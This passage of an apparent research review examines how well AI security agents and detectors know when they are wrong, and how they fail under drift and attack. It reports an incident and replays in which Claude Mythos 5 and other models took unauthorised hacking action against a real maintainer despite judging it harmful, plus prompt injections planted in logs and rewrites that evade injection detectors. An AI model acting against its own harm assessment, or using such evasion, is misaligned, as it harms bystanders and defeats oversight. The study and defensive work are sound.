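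The method also needs feedback on whether answers were right. MARGIN's calibration error rose by 30 to 34 percentage points when only the model with the highest corrected confidence received feedback. A security firm could have a similar problem if analysts check the alerts its agent passes on but rarely the ones it closes. Armstrong tested single answers that programs could check immediately, whereas a firm might not discover for months that its agent had wrongly closed an alert.

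### Early enough to stop an action

A monitor may have little time to act. In ALFWorld runs with at least one wrong step, Lin and colleagues found that the first came about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama. Both models reported an average confidence of about 0.85 at that step. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but at most 10% of them succeeded. Undoing the damage used up too many of the available steps.

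Some monitors can save work by ending a run early. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a model to predict the outcome of unfinished runs and stopped them when the model's confidence in either success or failure reached 90%. On two benchmarks of agents that use software tools, this stopped 45% and 37% of runs early, and the predictions for those runs were correct 84% and 90% of the time. On a third benchmark, which simulates medical consultations, the predictions were close to chance. Some of the correct predictions may reflect differences in task difficulty.

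Even an accurate prediction of failure can do harm if the agent responds badly to the intervention it triggers. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict when other agents would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On HotpotQA, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% under the least harmful version of the intervention.

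The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

where p is the share of tasks the agent would fail without help, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. In a trial on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of its tasks. It failed 89%, and the intervention did help slightly. At the same rates, an agent that failed 26 tasks in 100 would gain about 3 successes and lose about 41.

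Passing a case to an analyst is different because the analyst doesn't have to continue the agent's work. It requires a review and adds some delay, as in the earlier calculations. A false warning would then waste the analyst's time but wouldn't necessarily ruin a good investigation.

If a security agent investigates first and isolates a machine only at the end, the system can calculate a score from the whole investigation and check it just before the isolation, so it doesn't need a warning at the third step. Of the signals in these studies, features of the whole run have the best evidence for this purpose, although none of the studies tested them on security actions. Their AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 on the three benchmarks in the table is good enough to help choose which cases an analyst should review first, but many wrong decisions still score higher than right ones.

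An agent that disables accounts or blocks addresses while it is still investigating can't wait for a confidence score that arrives after the investigation ends. At that stage, the most reliable signal is how difficult the type of case tends to be, which can justify keeping the agent away from some alerts altogether. There is little evidence that confidence can show that a particular investigation is starting to go wrong in time to prevent the agent's first harmful action.

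## Do security agents hold back when evidence is weak?

An agent can also avoid harmful actions by waiting for enough evidence, even if it never states a probability. This restraint differs from calibration. For example, an agent could report a well-calibrated 0.6 for the accountant's login but show no restraint and isolate the laptop anyway. An agent that never isolates anything is restrained, though it may be unable to tell which logins are attacks. Most direct tests of security agents measure restraint, although some call it calibration.

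### Acting too early in simulated incidents

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) built a simulator in which an agent defends a company against an attack in progress. The attacker is a language model that moves through five fixed stages, from a phishing email to an attempt to steal data, unless the defender stops it. The defender has 15 steps, in which it can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset an account or submit its report. The simulator scores the containment actions the defender carries out and ignores any it only recommends.

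Barnes tested four models on 40 incidents each. The study's "false positive rate" is the share of incidents with at least one wrong containment, not the share of harmless cases treated as attacks. The study also reports how often the agent looked up trusted evidence about a target before acting against it.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Second column as a share of the first | Containments preceded by trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
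|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 (100%) | 33 (82.5%) | 83% | 38% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 (92.5%) | 26 (65%) | 70% | 54% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 (75%) | 23 (57.5%) | 77% | 43% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 (62.5%) | 18 (45%) | 72% | 39% | 10.6 |

Barnes calls GPT-5.2 uncalibrated and the other three models partially calibrated. Sonnet 4.5 made wrong containments in far fewer incidents than GPT-5.2, but mostly because it acted less often. When it did act, it made a wrong containment 72% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-5.2, and with so few incidents that difference could be due to chance. There is little sign that Sonnet 4.5 was better at choosing when to act.

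Counting incidents also makes the agents look worse than counting actions would. All four models made a little over 0.4 wrong containments for every right one, so roughly 30% of their containments were wrong. If an agent contains four things per incident and each has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, 76% of incidents will include a mistake. Still, the costs used earlier allowed at most one wrong isolation in ten, so 30% is far too high for unattended work.

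According to Barnes, every model identified the real threat when it acted, but also acted against other targets. Some of those mistakes came from text that the attacker had planted in emails and logs. When the planted text resembled ordinary security material, the agents acted in 15–25% of incidents on names that appeared only in that text.

OpenSec's overall score is a poor guide to restraint. A right containment earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 0.5 and each step costs 0.1. An agent trying to maximize its score should therefore spend a step on a containment whenever its probability p of being right satisfies

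p − 0.5(1 − p) − 0.1 > 0,

which means p above 0.4. The penalty for wrong actions of one type also stops growing at 1 point, according to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the benchmark's leaderboard. After two wrong isolations, another is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. Letting the attacker continue costs nothing, because Barnes wanted to measure wrong actions first and add a penalty for missed ones later. Sonnet 4.5, with the fewest bad incidents, had the lowest score of the four (2.37), while DeepSeek had the highest (3.45). Barnes warns against using the score alone to decide whether to deploy an agent.

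Barnes didn't train the four models on the score, so these rules didn't cause their behaviour. Qwen3-4B, a small model that Barnes trained on the score, acted in 75% of incidents and made a wrong containment in 70%, so nearly every incident in which it acted included a wrong containment.

Every incident in the test is a real attack, so it can't show whether an agent would leave a harmless alert alone, and the 15 incidents in which Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing were all failures to stop an attacker. The instructions list every containment tool with examples, which may encourage the agent to use them. Barnes also found that models acted less often in earlier versions of the incidents, which had less realistic information about where evidence came from. The rates may therefore depend as much on the test's design as on the models.

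All four models are now old. The February 2026 version of the leaderboard added Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and the highest share of incidents with a wrong containment rose to 97.5%. In further runs of the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up trusted evidence before 72% of its containments, more than any other model, but made a wrong containment in 92.5% of incidents. The evidence measure records only whether the agent looked up evidence, not whether that evidence justified the containment. According to the leaderboard, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 ran without a reasoning step, so a firm that turns reasoning on may get different results.

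### Closing alerts after finding nothing

In alert triage, the cautious choice is to pass the alert to an analyst, but agents often don't. Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, the source of the 1,247 alerts described earlier, by replaying four days of recorded company logs through a working log-search system. The agent receives one alert, decides what to search for, and then closes or escalates it. Some other tests make this easier. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), for example, supplies the files to be analysed, so an agent can't fail by searching in the wrong place.

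The five standard designs all used GPT-4.1. The simplest runs up to three searches and then decides. The second lets each result guide the next search, and the third repeats that process three times and takes a majority vote. The other two investigate and then review their own decision, either by criticizing it or by writing and answering questions to check it. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper, and the last row shows the redesign, AIDA.

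| Design | Attack alerts closed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Step by step | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Majority of three runs | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-criticism | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |
| AIDA | 7 (3.1%) | 12 |

Majority voting used more than five times as much text per alert as the single pass and missed 31 more attacks. The step-by-step agent wrongly closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did.

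The agents treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless, although it was not evidence either way. Across the five designs, agents that had found no records closed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts. Attacks therefore made up 18% of the alerts closed this way, the same share as in the whole benchmark. At a 0.18 probability of attack, closing an alert has an expected cost of 18 under the costs used earlier, compared with 2 for a review.

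This mistake is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless, so most of these closures turn out to be right.

Longer investigations didn't solve the problem. The step-by-step agent escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 11.9% after two empty searches. Some of this difference may be because attacks that leave few traces are harder to recognize. But the single-pass and step-by-step agents escalated similar shares of attacks when they found any records (72.4% and 69.7%). The step-by-step agent did worse overall largely because it ended up with no records more often.

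The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert, even though closing it usually ends the investigation. Four of the five designs made fewer successful searches before closing alerts than before escalating them.

Self-review made the agents' decisions less accurate overall. The self-criticizing agent changed 95 decisions, 16 from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. In 74 of those changes, it had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the evidence it already had. The agent with checking questions changed 25 decisions from wrong to right and 132 from right to wrong.

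Disagreement between the designs was more useful. At least one of the five designs chose to escalate in 199 of the 225 attack alerts and 143 of the 1,022 harmless ones. A firm that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would send 27% of alerts to analysts and miss 11.6% of attacks, which is much better than any single design. Even then, 26 of the 905 alerts that all five closed were attacks. That is 2.9%, slightly above the 2% at which closing was worthwhile in the earlier example.

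### Asking for more evidence before closing an alert

AIDA makes closing an alert harder than escalating it. One agent investigates, then gives a verdict and its confidence in it. A second agent, which sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, challenges the verdict. A third decides or asks for another round of searches. The system needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert, and can close one only if it has a positive reason to think the activity is harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing. It records a search that finds nothing as a gap in the evidence.

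The system made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%) to analysts. This increased their workload, but 218 of those alerts were real attacks.

The low miss rate comes mainly from two kinds of attack. Scans of websites for hidden directories or for WordPress flaws account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA missed three of those 220. It missed four of the other five, including all three alerts about scans for network services. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but the overall rate of 3.1% shouldn't be read as the miss rate for attacks in general. A second test had more varied attacks, including stolen passwords, remote commands and data theft. Of its 337 alerts, 20 were attacks, and AIDA missed one of them after a search that returned only the original alert.

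Most of the improvement may not require three agents. Tsegai and colleagues also ran the first agent alone on a sample of 300 alerts, with its new instructions and the same search records. It missed four of 54 attacks, as many as the full system did. It escalated five harmless alerts, compared with one for the full system, but used less than a fifth as much text. The reviewers seem to have reduced false alarms, while the fall in missed attacks came from the first agent's setup.

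The agent's instructions are a likely cause. They tell it to treat closing an alert as the riskier decision, to try other searches when the first ones find little, and to remember that the alert may be the only trace of a scan. The last instruction suits this benchmark particularly well, and Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. A firm could cheaply test similar instructions on its own alerts before building a system of several agents.

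Results also depended on the model. With the full system, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts. Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 attacks, but more than a third of the alerts it escalated were harmless. Llama 3.1 8B caught only five of the 54.

### Whether these agents' confidence tracks their errors

Neither OpenSec nor ALERT-BENCH tests calibration in the sense used here. OpenSec doesn't require agents to give a probability. AIDA's agents state their confidence, but Tsegai and colleagues don't compare it with how often the agents were right. They also instruct the deciding agent to weigh the evidence instead of applying a threshold. In the one case they describe in detail, the first agent was 0.95 confident that a harmless series of mail logins was an attack.

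The second agent challenged each verdict with a reported strength from 0 to 1. The strength was at least 0.8 for all 31 verdicts that the deciding agent overturned and at most 0.2 for the 1,216 that it upheld. All 31 reversals were correct, because in each case the first agent's verdict had been to escalate a harmless alert.

Challenge strength can't help identify the errors that remain, although it looks like an excellent confidence signal. The system's seven missed attacks and 12 false alarms are all among the 1,216 upheld verdicts, so each had a challenge strength of 0.2 or less. A firm that sent strongly challenged cases to analysts would catch none of these errors. The score's separation of upheld verdicts from the rest is also partly built in, because the deciding agent saw the score and had instructions to read anything below 0.4 as near agreement.

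*Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) directly compares confidence with errors. In the study, language models diagnosed failed Wi-Fi connections from recordings of network traffic. They looked for faults rather than attacks, but the evidence is often incomplete, as it is in security investigations. The study used 87 recordings, some reviewed by two experts, for a total of 104 cases.

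Stated confidence was nearly useless. It was exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases, and its AUROC for detecting cases that needed review was 0.57. Henry and colleagues therefore calculated a score from the behaviour of an ensemble. Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined each recording three times with different instructions, and Llama 3.3 70B gave a second opinion. The score combined three things:

- whether the evidence that the model cited existed and supported its verdict
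- how far the three runs agreed
- how far the two models agreed

This score ranged from 0.075 to 0.625, varying much more than stated confidence, but it didn't predict errors either. Its AUROC was 0.55 for the ensemble's own verdicts, a quarter of which counted as errors. The runs often agreed that nothing was wrong when there was a fault.

A single run missed 22 of the 104 faults, but the majority vote missed 52. In each of those 52 cases, at least one of the nine diagnoses from the three runs had identified the fault but was outvoted. One of the three sets of instructions told the model to abstain if it couldn't prove a fault, which may have contributed. Every recording contained a fault, so the study can't show how many false alarms a less cautious rule would cause.

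Henry and colleagues then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, compare all the diagnoses with the recording and with an expert's notes. This reduced the errors to four in 100 cases. The ensemble score's AUROC for those errors was 0.41, but four errors are too few for this figure to mean much. Some of the improvement may be an artefact, because a similar process with the same models had produced the reference answers.

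They conclude that low agreement means a recording is hard to interpret, not that the diagnosis is wrong. The agreement score could still help a firm choose cases for analysts to study, but it doesn't narrow them down much, because it was below 0.5 for 92 of 103 cases. The design calls for a person to review any case below 0.70, which was all 103.

### Code that only looks dangerous

Evidence can also be weak because a suspicious pattern has an innocent explanation. *The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, introduces Deception Benchmark, a set of code samples that tests for such cases. About half the samples are vulnerable. The rest look vulnerable but include something that blocks the attack, such as a database query that handles a user's text safely. Some samples come in pairs with identical code, where one version is safe only because of a network rule supplied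 with it.

AWS asked 12 models to classify 9,695 samples, first with a direct question and then with a prompt based on proving that an attack would work. Here are four of the models:

| Model | Safe code flagged, direct | Vulnerable code missed, direct | Safe code flagged, proof | Vulnerable code missed, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
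| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |

When asked directly whether code had a flaw, most models flagged nearly everything. Asking for proof made every model more cautious about flagging code, but also made them all miss more real flaws. AWS considers a model practical only if its rates of false alarms and missed flaws are both below 10%, and no model achieved this with either prompt.

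Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.4 with both prompts, while Opus 5 was much better than Opus 4.6 at recognizing safe code when asked directly.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary code. AWS tested draft samples on leading models and discarded or hardened those that the models classified easily, so high error rates were intended. The models also had to answer in one pass, without tools. AWS doubts that repeated attempts would help much, since no test can confirm that code is safe. Access to more evidence might help, as it did for the code-review agents that Xiong and Zhang tested.

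The models gave verdicts without probabilities, so the benchmark measures neither calibration nor ranking ability. But it shows how much a model's readiness to raise an alarm can depend on the question's wording. A firm that changes its agent's prompt should therefore measure the false-positive and false-negative rates again and refit any calibration curve.

Models also erred in opposite directions across the three agent and code tests. They isolated too much in OpenSec, closed too many alerts in ALERT-BENCH and flagged too much code when AWS asked them directly. A general instruction to be cautious could easily make one of these problems worse, because caution means doing nothing in OpenSec but raising an alarm in ALERT-BENCH.

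### When an agent acts against its own assessment

An agent may judge a situation correctly and still not hold back. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model took unauthorised action against a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published that October, that no real-world harm resulted.

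In the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. Just before the harmful step, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

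After about four added facts, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with 16 added facts. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing it. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

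Between 11% and 57% of the runs that led to an attack, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about real-world harm. When Mythos 5 did consider real-world harm, it often argued, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was part of the simulation.

These were hacking tests with the models' usual cyber safeguards turned off, so the rates don't carry over to an agent that triages alerts. The models also judged harm rather than giving a probability. But the gap matters for any rule that relies on what an agent says about its own decision. Kumaran and colleagues had already found that models don't reliably apply a confidence threshold given in a prompt, and in these tests, answering a direct question correctly didn't stop the models from acting.

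A firm could have a separate program ask the model the question before each harmful action and block the action if the answer is unfavourable. In the replay, this would have stopped many attacks once the model had several facts about the maintainer. With fewer facts, Mythos 5 often answered wrongly as well, so the program would have let the attack through.

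## Does calibration survive new data and deliberate attack?

Calibrated thresholds and conformal guarantees both rely on future cases resembling the calibration set. A firm that fits its agent's Platt curve to last year's alerts gets probabilities that were right for last year's alerts. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, describe three ways in which the data can change. For the accountant's login, they might look like this:

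- **The inputs change.** The firm opens an office abroad, and foreign logins become common.
- **The base rate changes.** A phishing campaign makes stolen passwords ten times as common, but attacks and harmless logins each look the same as before.
- **The meaning of the evidence changes.** Intruders start working through the accountant's own laptop, so a login from that laptop is no longer a good sign.

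The odds correction described earlier accounts for a change in the base rate, but not for the other two changes. A change in meaning is especially hard to notice because the inputs can look exactly the same as before.

All three can happen without anyone trying to fool the agent. An attacker who studies the agent is a separate problem, because they can look for inputs on which it is both wrong and confident.

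### Ordinary change

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured how well several methods stayed calibrated on photographs distorted in 16 ways, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortion grew. Ensembles of ten networks also got worse, though less than the other methods. This is probably because temperature scaling applies the same correction to every case, while the members of an ensemble can disagree more on unfamiliar cases.

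Malware researchers tried rejecting programs that look unlike past data. Transcend (2017) and its successor Transcendent (Barbero et al.) use the tools of conformal prediction to look for signs that that method's assumptions have failed. Suppose a classifier calls a new app harmless. The system measures how unusual the app is compared with 1,000 past harmless apps. If 12 of them are at least as unusual, the app's p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012. If the p-value is below the threshold for that class, the system rejects the app and an analyst examines it.

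This catches malware that looks strange, but not malware that looks like an ordinary harmless app. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family that the classifier's features can't distinguish from harmless apps. Malware from that family would get high p-values for the "harmless" class, so the system would accept the wrong verdicts.

In *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) combined four Android malware detectors with six ways of producing confidence scores to make 24 detectors. On test apps from the same collection as the training data, all 24 were at least 98% accurate, with calibration errors of 0.015 or less. On apps from another collection, accuracy fell to between 53% and 83%, and calibration errors rose to between 0.21 and 0.48. Temperature scaling barely changed any detector's calibration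 error on apps from that second collection.

Part of this drop occurred because malware made up 12% of the apps in the first collection and 97% in the second. But one detector's average accuracy over the two classes, malware and benign apps, also fell, from 98% to 78%, and that measure doesn't depend on the share of malware.

Detectors were still generally more accurate when their confidence was higher, both in the second collection and on apps one to two years newer than the training data. However, most detectors had high confidence on most of the newer apps, including many they got wrong, so declining to classify the low-confidence ones could remove only some of the errors.

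Later work made these tests more realistic by retraining the detectors over time. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score on Android apps over 30 months. Every month, the researchers retrained each classifier after adding correct labels for 400 apps, chosen mainly because the classifier was uncertain about them. They also reset each threshold monthly, using the previous six months' scores, so that the system would decline to classify about 400 apps a month, which was 11.7% of the apps on average.

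They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of malware verdicts that are right. Here are four of the combinations:

| Classifier and score | Effect of declining on F1 of accepted apps | AUROC for errors, first six months | AUROC for errors, last six months | Apps declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, own confidence | −7.4 points | 0.72 | 0.65 | 9.9% |
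| DeepDrebin, Transcendent | +7.0 points | 0.71 | 0.61 | 11.4% |
| HCC, own confidence | −13.3 points | 0.64 | 0.65 | 10.2% |
| HCC, comparison with similar past apps | +4.1 points | 0.62 | 0.48 | 16.2% |

For nine of the 16 combinations, declining to classify uncertain apps lowered F1 on the rest. A classifier's own confidence is often low for malware it barely recognizes, so the system withholds many correct detections. Transcendent's scores avoided this problem and improved F1 by 6 to 7 points. But they didn't slow the decline in F1, which was between 0.8 and 1.6 points a month for every combination. Transcendent's ability to rank errors also declined faster than that of the underlying classifiers.

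With every score, the 400 apps rated most uncertain contained at most 31% of a month's errors. One score, based on an app's distance from typical training examples, did worst on the apps it rated most familiar, where it should have been most reliable. About 17% of verdicts on the most familiar 1% were wrong, twice the overall error rate. The steady decline in F1 doesn't seem universal, since F1 mostly stayed level or improved on three older collections.

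A threshold can also fail while the ranking stays useful. In *X-LocVul*, Le and Huynh (2026) used validation data to choose a threshold for a detector of vulnerable C and C++ functions, then applied that threshold to code from a later period. The detector still ranked vulnerable functions above safe ones fairly well (AUROC 0.782), but at the old threshold it found none of the vulnerable functions in any of five training runs. Its accuracy was 96.6%, about what it would have scored by calling every function safe.

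The threshold was already very strict. In the main test, a comparable version of the detector found only 4.7% of vulnerable functions, so the later drop to zero was small. Le and Huynh didn't keep the individual probabilities, so nobody can check how much a new threshold would have recovered.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Li and colleagues also tested their 24 detectors against deliberate evasion. They trained their own copy of one detector, DeepDrebin, and altered 1,100 malicious apps until the apps fooled the copy, while keeping their malicious functions. They then gave the altered apps to all the detectors. The ranges below cover the six ways of producing confidence scores.

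| Detector | Evidence it uses | Original malware caught | Altered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | Permissions, system calls and other listed features | 96–97% | 0% |
| MultimodalNN | Five kinds of features, including permissions and text | 97–98% | 0% |
| DeepDroid | Sequences of low-level instructions | 87–95% | 84–94% |
| Droidetec | Sequences of function calls | 98–99% | 66–81% |

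The strongest attack defeated DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN completely, and no confidence method gave a warning. The calibration error was at least 0.99 in every case, which means the detectors gave the test apps, all of them malware, an average malware probability of 0.01 or less. Ensembles of ten networks were as certain as single networks, because the same alteration fooled all ten. A system that abstained on its least confident cases would have accepted these apps as harmless.

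DeepDroid and Droidetec did better because they rely on evidence the attack wasn't designed to change. Li and colleagues had no effective way to attack those two directly, so the results don't show how they would fare against an attacker who targeted them.

When a weaker attack made malware resemble harmless apps, DeepDrebin still caught 65–70% of it. So evasion doesn't always defeat a detector, but a firm can't assume it will face only weak attacks.

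### Calibration and deferral for prompt injection

Some firms put a detector in front of an agent to block prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text the agent reads, such as the messages planted in OpenSec.

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, October 2026) tested four such detectors. Two were small classifiers from Meta's Prompt Guard 2 family. The third was Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities, and the fourth was GPT-5.5, prompted to give an attack probability. Lan and colleagues fixed all prompts, temperatures and thresholds using separate data, then ran the detectors on 47,611 new examples. These included direct attacks, attacks hidden in documents, disguised attacks and harmless text that resembles an attack.

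| Detector | AUROC, attacks against harmless text | Attacks missed at 0.5 | Harmless text flagged at 0.5 | Mean attack probability of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 17.1% | 13.0% | 0.059 |
| Jev | 0.871 | 64.9% | 4.8% | 0.163 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.757 | 93.2% | 10.0% | 0.011 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.714 | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.017 |

The larger Prompt Guard model missed 39,119 attacks, assigning them an average attack probability of only 0.0107.

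Temperature scaling raised that average to 0.287 but caught none of them. It only divides the log odds by T, so it can't move a score across 0.5. With T = 5, for example, 0.0107 becomes 0.29. The misses looked less certain, and the overall calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.571.

A lower threshold or a Platt curve with a constant B could have flagged some of these attacks, but it would also have flagged more harmless text, because the model ranked attacks above harmless text poorly. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless text, the model would have caught only 1.2% of the attacks.

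Lan and colleagues then had each detector other than GPT-5.5 pass its most uncertain cases to GPT-5.5 for a final decision. To reduce missed attacks to 1%, the detectors had to pass on at least 91.8% of all inputs. Because the most uncertain cases go first, attacks that a detector confidently missed are passed on only after most of the easy cases. Temperature scaling did not change the share of inputs that the Prompt Guard models had to pass on, since it does not change how cases are ranked by uncertainty.

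Even then, the combined systems blocked 41–46% of harmless inputs. GPT-5.5's threshold was set to avoid missed attacks, even if that meant almost any number of false alarms. On the data used to set it, GPT-5.5 missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of the harmless text. The 91.8% therefore applies to these detectors paired with this reviewer, and a better reviewer might allow a smaller share.

### What a test with 88% attacks can show

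Attacks made up 88.2% of the examples, far more than any firm would normally see. With fewer attacks, the larger Prompt Guard model would look much better calibrated even if it missed the same share of them. It missed 93% of the attacks, and these misses were 82.2% of all examples and accounted for nearly all of its calibration error of 0.821. If only 1% of inputs were attacks and the model still missed 93% of them, the misses would be 0.9% of inputs and could add at most about 0.01 to the calibration error.

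The mix of attacks and harmless inputs also distorts the costs. Lan and colleagues give an example in which a missed attack costs 100, a wrongly blocked input 1 and a review 0.5. The system with the larger Prompt Guard model costs 1.39 per input when it misses 1% of attacks. Blocking everything would cost only 0.12 per input, because so few of the inputs are harmless.

The AUROC figures don't depend directly on the share of attacks, but they also need careful interpretation. Most of the attacks came from one benchmark and nearly all the harmless text from another, so the figures partly measure how the detectors respond to differences between the benchmarks.

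*Confidently Wrong* shows the opposite effect in a test with few attacks. For one Prompt Guard detector, the calibration error was 0.062 over 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, but 0.907 over the attacks alone. The paper proves that m confident misses among N cases can add at most m/N to the overall error, however dangerous the misses are. A firm should therefore measure calibration on attacks separately.

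A detector that is poorly calibrated on attacks can still be useful. With a threshold of 0.004, the same detector caught 78% of those 60 attacks and flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents. The probabilities it gave most attacks were far too low, but usually higher than those it gave harmless text.

The paper's main result is that three detectors, each with a fixed threshold, were at least 99% confident whenever they missed an attack. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the misses in the study by Lan and colleagues. The three detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack they missed necessarily had a predicted probability below 0.028. Lan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, so a missed attack could have had a probability close to 0.5.

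*Confidently Wrong* also reports that an automatic rewriter with no access to a detector's inner workings could push the detector's miss rate close to 100% by making attacks read like harmless prose. Some of the rewritten attacks still worked.

Similar problems affect guard models, which judge whether a request to a chatbot or its answer is unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al.) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. Average calibration errors were 0.14 to 0.29 on requests and 0.11 to 0.28 on answers. Of the models examined closely, most gave confidence above 0.9 to most of their verdicts.

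The WildGuard model had an F1 of 92.8% on requests written to get around safety rules, but its calibration error was 0.349. At that F1, at most about 13% of its verdicts could be wrong, so overconfidence can explain no more than about 0.13 of the error. The rest would have to come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. Temperature scaling helped most when models judged answers. For requests, correcting a model's general leaning towards one verdict worked better and needed no labelled cases.

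### Monitoring and refitting

Supporters of calibrated thresholds reply that a firm can watch for change and refit the curve when it finds any, so no firm should fit it once and leave it.

Some monitoring needs no labels. If new harmless apps resemble past ones, about 5% of them should have a p-value below 0.05. If 12% of 1,000 new apps that the classifier calls harmless fall below that threshold, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But this check detects only changes that affect the scores, so it can't detect a change in what the same evidence means. It would also probably miss an intruder who gets ten alerts closed among 50,000.

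Refitting works best when a model's scores still rank cases well and only the threshold is wrong. X-LocVul may be such a case. In a clearer example from *Confidently Wrong*, a language model used as a detector missed 80.5% of one type of attack at its old threshold, but its AUROC for that type was 0.909, so a new threshold could have caught many more. No sensible threshold would have helped DeepDrebin, which assigned altered malware a near-zero probability of being malicious.

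Refitting also requires recent labels that are correct and representative. If 1% of alerts are attacks, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten. If thorough investigation shows that the agent missed three of those ten, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Labeling the most uncertain alerts instead may produce more useful training examples, but it tends to leave out confident mistakes. That may be one reason the classifiers in Herzog and colleagues' test kept getting worse despite 400 new labels a month.

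Their thresholds also did not produce the intended workload, even with monthly resets. Thirteen of the 16 combinations declined fewer apps than planned, and one declined twice as many as planned. Le and Huynh recommend storing each threshold with its validation data, validation date and expected share of vulnerable code, so that the firm can tell when the threshold no longer applies.

Refitting assumes that the next cases will resemble the most recent ones. That may be reasonable when software changes gradually, but an attacker can switch methods the day after a refit. In Santillana's earlier test, labels from one wave of attacks hardly improved the probabilities for the next.

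### Guarantees against changes an attacker can make

Conformal prediction can allow for some deliberate changes to the input. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) studies language models that sort network traffic into five classes. Li randomly altered features that an attacker controls, such as the number of packets sent, and checked how often the predicted set of labels still contained the right one. The target was 95% of the time.

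With a threshold set on unaltered traffic, the rate fell to about 85% on one dataset, 36–39% on another and 8–9% on the third. Li then calibrated on traffic altered in the same random way, which restored the rate to 94–97%. Usually only one label remained on the first dataset, but an average of more than four of the five remained on the second, so an agent that acts only when one label is left would have declined most cases there.

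A standard remedy for distribution shift is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the altered traffic. This was much less reliable. On the third dataset, three runs of the same test gave rates of 16%, 64% and 73%.

The matched calibration assumes that the firm knows how the attacker will alter the traffic and can produce similar examples. Li also proves a bound for cases where the attacker does something else:

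P(right label kept) ≥ 1 − α − δ,

where α is the error limit and δ is the distance between the distributions of scores in calibration and in use. If δ is 0.1, a 95% guarantee becomes an 85% guarantee. Unfortunately, the firm can't know δ before the attack. Li simulated an attacker who tried 20 alterations and kept the one that made the true label look least likely to the model. On the second dataset, the rate fell to about 87% for one model and 76–79% for another.

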